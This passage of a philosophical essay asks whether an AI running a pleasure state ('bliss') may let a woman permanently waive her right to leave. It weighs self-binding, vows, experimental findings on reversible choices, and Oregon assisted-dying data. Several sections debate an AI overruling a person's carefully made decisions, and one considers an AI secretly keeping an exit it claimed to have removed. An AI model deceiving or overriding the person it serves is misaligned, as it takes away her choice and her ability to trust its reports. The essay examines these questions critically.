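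William Edmundson's *Comments on Richard Arneson's “Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism”* (2005) replies on Feinberg's behalf that Arneson plays down certain drawbacks of paternalism, though Edmundson allows that they may be worth accepting. One likely drawback in this case is that if an AI may overrule the most carefully prepared decision of a person's life, she can't be confident that it will respect her other decisions. Arneson could answer that the AI should overrule her only when it interferes very little and protects her from something very bad, but the AI itself would judge whether those conditions were met.

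### Tying oneself to the mast

Having an exit could also hurt her. The economist Thomas Schelling spent much of his career studying cases in which people do better with fewer options. For example, a shop assistant who can't open the safe is in less danger from robbers than one who can. Schelling also described a cocaine addiction clinic in Denver that let patients blackmail themselves. A doctor could write a letter to the state medical board confessing his drug use, and the clinic would post it if he failed a random test.

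The woman may also want to give up the exit because of what could happen if she kept it. Over fifty years of reviews, she may well arrive at one in an unusually bleak mood and ask to leave. Her brother might also press her to come out and sign the papers for the family house, which he would have no reason to try if she couldn't leave. These are sensible reasons to bind herself, and she could hold them without being confused.

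The philosopher Jon Elster named *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) after the standard example of self-binding. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his orders until the ship is past. The woman in bliss wants almost the reverse, to be tied up next to the song. Ulysses also expects his crew to untie him. The psychiatric directives that people write while well are temporary too, because the writer can cancel them once the episode has ended. If the woman in bliss waived her exit, she would have no later chance to cancel the waiver.

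She could reply that Ulysses protected a lasting plan from a passing impulse, and that she is doing the same. Her wish for bliss has lasted ten years, while her bleak moods last a week. That is a good reply if she has stated the wish at baseline, when nothing was producing it artificially. But it only justifies guarding against the moods she expects. The waiver would also stop her from acting on a change of heart in her thirtieth year, even if she reached it through careful thought and not in a bleak mood.

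Elster later became more sceptical of treating constitutions as a nation's way of binding itself. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he stressed that the people who write them are usually trying to bind others. A fifty-year waiver may have the same problem if the woman it binds at eighty has little in common with the one who signed it at thirty. Schelling noticed that the law gives people little help with binding themselves in any case. Someone has to hold the promiser to her promise, and if she is the one who does that, she can always release herself from it.

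A religious vow is a more encouraging comparison, because people make vows for life and others admire them for it. The Catholic Church uses something like trial periods and exit rights. A woman who wants to become a nun spends at least a year as a novice, then normally takes temporary vows for three to six years before committing herself for life. Church authorities can still release her from her final vows, and in most modern states no court would force her to remain, so she keeps her vow by choosing to stay.

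Bliss that a person can leave could resemble a vow. A woman might regard staying as a commitment, ask others not to keep questioning it, and renew it when she felt doubts. If she could no longer leave, she would have no commitment to keep, because she would stay whatever she chose. So if she wants the waiver in order to make a vow, she has a reason to keep the option to leave and ask only for an end to the reviews. If she wants the waiver for protection against herself or her brother, a vow is the wrong comparison.

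### What an unused exit costs

The case for making the exit compulsory compares the harm it prevents for people who would waive it by mistake with the burden it puts on everyone else. Suppose that bliss is worth 10 a year to people it suits and −10 to people it doesn't, that ordinary life is worth 0, and that one in a hundred people who ask for a waiver is mistaken. With no exit, a mistaken person loses 500 over fifty years. If she can leave and does so after two years, she loses only 20, so the exit saves her 480. Spread over the other 99 people, that is a little under 5 each, or about 1% of the 500 each gets from bliss. On these figures, the exit is worth keeping for everyone as long as it reduces a contented person's total by less than that.

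An unlocked door surely passes, since a contented person may go a year without thinking about it. A ten-hour break every two years would also pass, since the loss was about 0.6% in the earlier example. A month-long break fails because the lost time alone is about 4%. If one person in ten were mistaken, the limit would rise to about 11% and the month would pass, as long as it was dull rather than miserable.

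These figures assume that the mistaken people leave. If bliss makes nine out of ten of them no longer want to, the exit does a tenth as much good, and the acceptable loss drops to about 0.1%. An unlocked door might still fall within that limit, but even the ten-hour break would exceed it.

The case against a compulsory exit is that having one may make people less satisfied with their choice, even if they never use it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested this by teaching a photography course at Harvard. Sixty-four students took pictures of their time at the university, printed two and had to give one up. Some could change their minds over the next few days, and the others had to make a final choice. When asked again, the students who couldn't swap had grown fonder of the print they kept, compared with those who could. Only one student made a swap. More than a week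 after the choice, when nobody could still swap, the difference seemed to persist, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Other students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to how they felt.

Students who knew their choice was final might have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment, in which 60 students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. The experimenter told them only afterwards whether they could exchange the poster. Fifteen minutes later, students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it about 0.7 of a place higher than before, while those who could ranked it no higher. In a third study, most people said they would prefer to be in the group that could exchange its posters.

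Gilbert and Ebert suggest that people try to change what they dislike and accept it only when they can't, so they keep looking for faults while a choice remains open. They also cite the psychologist David Myers on divorce. If unhappy couples can separate, the couples who remain should be happier on average, yet satisfaction among married Americans had fallen over the previous 25 years. Myers wondered whether the acceptability of divorce had made marriage feel less settled. It may have, but the many other changes to American marriages in those years could also explain the decline.

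The experiments were small, with 25 people in the photography study's main comparison and 29 in the poster study's. The poster result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Lottie Bullens and colleagues later reported related findings, including that people who could still reverse a decision seemed to have less working memory to spare, as if they were still thinking about it. Because these later experiments used different methods, they support the general idea more than they confirm the size of the original effect.

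Results from photographs and posters may also be a poor guide to bliss. The students liked their prints more because they had persuaded themselves to, and someone whose pleasure comes straight from an electrode doesn't need persuading. An exit would probably trouble her most when someone reminded her of it at a review, and hardly at all in between. People also come to accept bad choices, so if sealing the exit made the woman more content, that would benefit her but wouldn't show that she had been right to ask for it.

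Experiments cannot settle one remaining objection. A compulsory exit may make someone who wants to give up the way back feel that nobody quite believes her. An AI that never lets her give up an option would treat her as undecided for the rest of her life. Most people would find it wearing if a registrar kept their divorce papers ready and wrote every other year to ask whether they wanted to sign.

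### Fewer questions

The AI could ask less often as her answers accumulate. If it held reviews at years 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, doubling the interval each time, she would have five reviews in fifty years instead of 25. If everyone has a 5% chance of leaving at each review, about 77% would still be in bliss after fifty years, compared with 28% under two-yearly reviews. Over a thousand years, the doubling schedule gives nine reviews and about 63% would remain, whereas practically nobody would remain after 500 two-yearly reviews.

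Doubling the time between reviews also has a natural justification. Saying yes after fifteen years is stronger evidence that a person wants to stay than saying yes after one, so the AI has less reason to keep checking. Someone who changes her mind just after a review never has to wait much longer for the next one than she has already spent in bliss. After the fifth review, though, she would have to wait 32 years.

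Whether an option-preserving AI would accept this depends on the rate at which it discounts her goals, and nobody has a good way to choose that rate. Suppose that she can leave only at reviews and always does if she has an outside goal. If the AI discounts her goals by 1% a year, her power at the start of an interval is 3.25 bits when the wait is two years and 2.50 bits when it is 32 years. If the AI discounts them by 1% a month, her power is 2.69 bits for the two-year wait and practically 0 for the 32-year wait.

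The schedule also reintroduces the waiver in practice, though no one has granted it. A woman who enters bliss at 30 would have her fifth review at 61 and her sixth at 93. If she says yes at 61, she is probably agreeing to bliss for the rest of her life, which has much the same effect as signing a waiver. An AI that objects to waivers should therefore object to the fifth review too. If it accepts that review, it would struggle to explain why she couldn't have signed a waiver at 40.

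A better compromise would let her give up the reviews for good but keep an exit that opened only if she asked. If the questions were what she disliked, this gives her everything she wanted. Heitzig and Potham's AI could also agree, as long as she would leave readily if she had a reason, though partly because it ignores the loss of a wish to leave. Someone who thinks that such a wish deserves protection would say that the AI had in effect allowed permanent bliss, because she would never want to use the exit.

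This compromise also doesn't help the woman who wants the exit itself removed. If an AI told her that the exit was gone but secretly kept it working, it would override her own judgement of what matters to her. Arneson makes this objection to a smaller lie, in which someone exaggerates the dangers of smoking to keep a friend called Sally from starting. The secret exit would give the woman the peace of mind that Gilbert and Ebert's students got from a final choice, and the AI could let her out if she ever begged to leave, but the lie probably wouldn't work for long. Once people learned that the AI did this, nobody would believe that any exit had really gone. A person who did believe the lie might also stop pleading to leave because she thought it was hopeless.

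### A final choice that the law allows

Assisted dying is the closest thing to a waiver that existing law permits. Oregon has one of the oldest systems. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), a patient must be at least 18, able to make and communicate her own health care decisions, and ill with a disease that will kill her within six months. Two doctors must confirm this. Under the standard procedure, she makes two oral requests at least 15 days apart and one written request in front of two witnesses. A doctor can then prescribe a lethal dose, which she must take herself. Since 2020, the waiting periods have not applied to patients who are likely to die within 15 days of their first request.

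Mill recommended similar formalities for the sale of poisons. The seller would record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, perhaps with a third person present as a witness. He thought this would deter misuse without stopping anyone with a legitimate reason to buy.

In 2025, 637 people received prescriptions under the Act. By late January 2026, the Oregon Health Authority knew that 358 of them (56%) had died from taking the drugs and that 100 (16%) had died of other causes without taking them. It did not yet know whether the other 179 had taken them. So between 16% and 44% of recipients had not taken the drugs by then. The Authority reported almost the same pattern for 2024, when 96 of 607 recipients (16%) died without taking the drugs. Some of these people presumably changed their minds, while others may have died too soon or become too ill to swallow. Some may have found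 it enough to have the drugs available.

The waiting periods are a limited safeguard. In 2025, 193 patients, or 30%, were exempt from them, and doctors referred only two patients for a psychological or psychiatric evaluation. The important safeguard may be that the patient takes the last step herself. She can keep the drugs as long as she likes and reconsider every day. One patient who died in 2025 had first asked for the drugs almost seven years earlier.

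An AI could copy this. After repeated requests at baseline and a long wait, it could give the woman a switch that would permanently close the exit, and let her decide whether and when to use it. If she resembled the patients who never took the drugs, she might keep the switch for years and find that she didn't need it. Byrnes's worries about persuasion would matter less, because she could decide with nobody else in the room. But the switch should work only while she is at baseline, since otherwise an hour of bliss could be enough to make her use it.

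The comparison with dying has limits, however. People who qualify in Oregon are close to death, so they give up months, although 24 of the 400 who took the drugs in 2025 had outlived their six-month prognosis. The woman in bliss would give up decades. Of those 400 people, 89% had told their doctors they were concerned about losing autonomy, and 89% that they were less able to do what made life enjoyable. Most were already losing their options, while she would be closing options that were still open. An option-preserving AI might therefore tolerate Oregon's law but refuse her the switch, since a dying patient has much less future to protect.

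Death also leaves nobody behind to regret the decision, whereas a mistaken choice of sealed bliss could leave someone alive for fifty years, wanting to get out and unable to. This is a reason a society might let people choose death but not permanent pleasure, even though death is more drastic. The strength of that reason depends on whether the bliss might fail. If it did, through tolerance or a fault in the device, the woman would be trapped in a state she had never agreed to. A waiver could at least make an exception for that, with a monitor that reopened the exit if her pleasure stopped. She could hardly object, because she had asked to be kept in bliss, and the monitor would act only once it was over.
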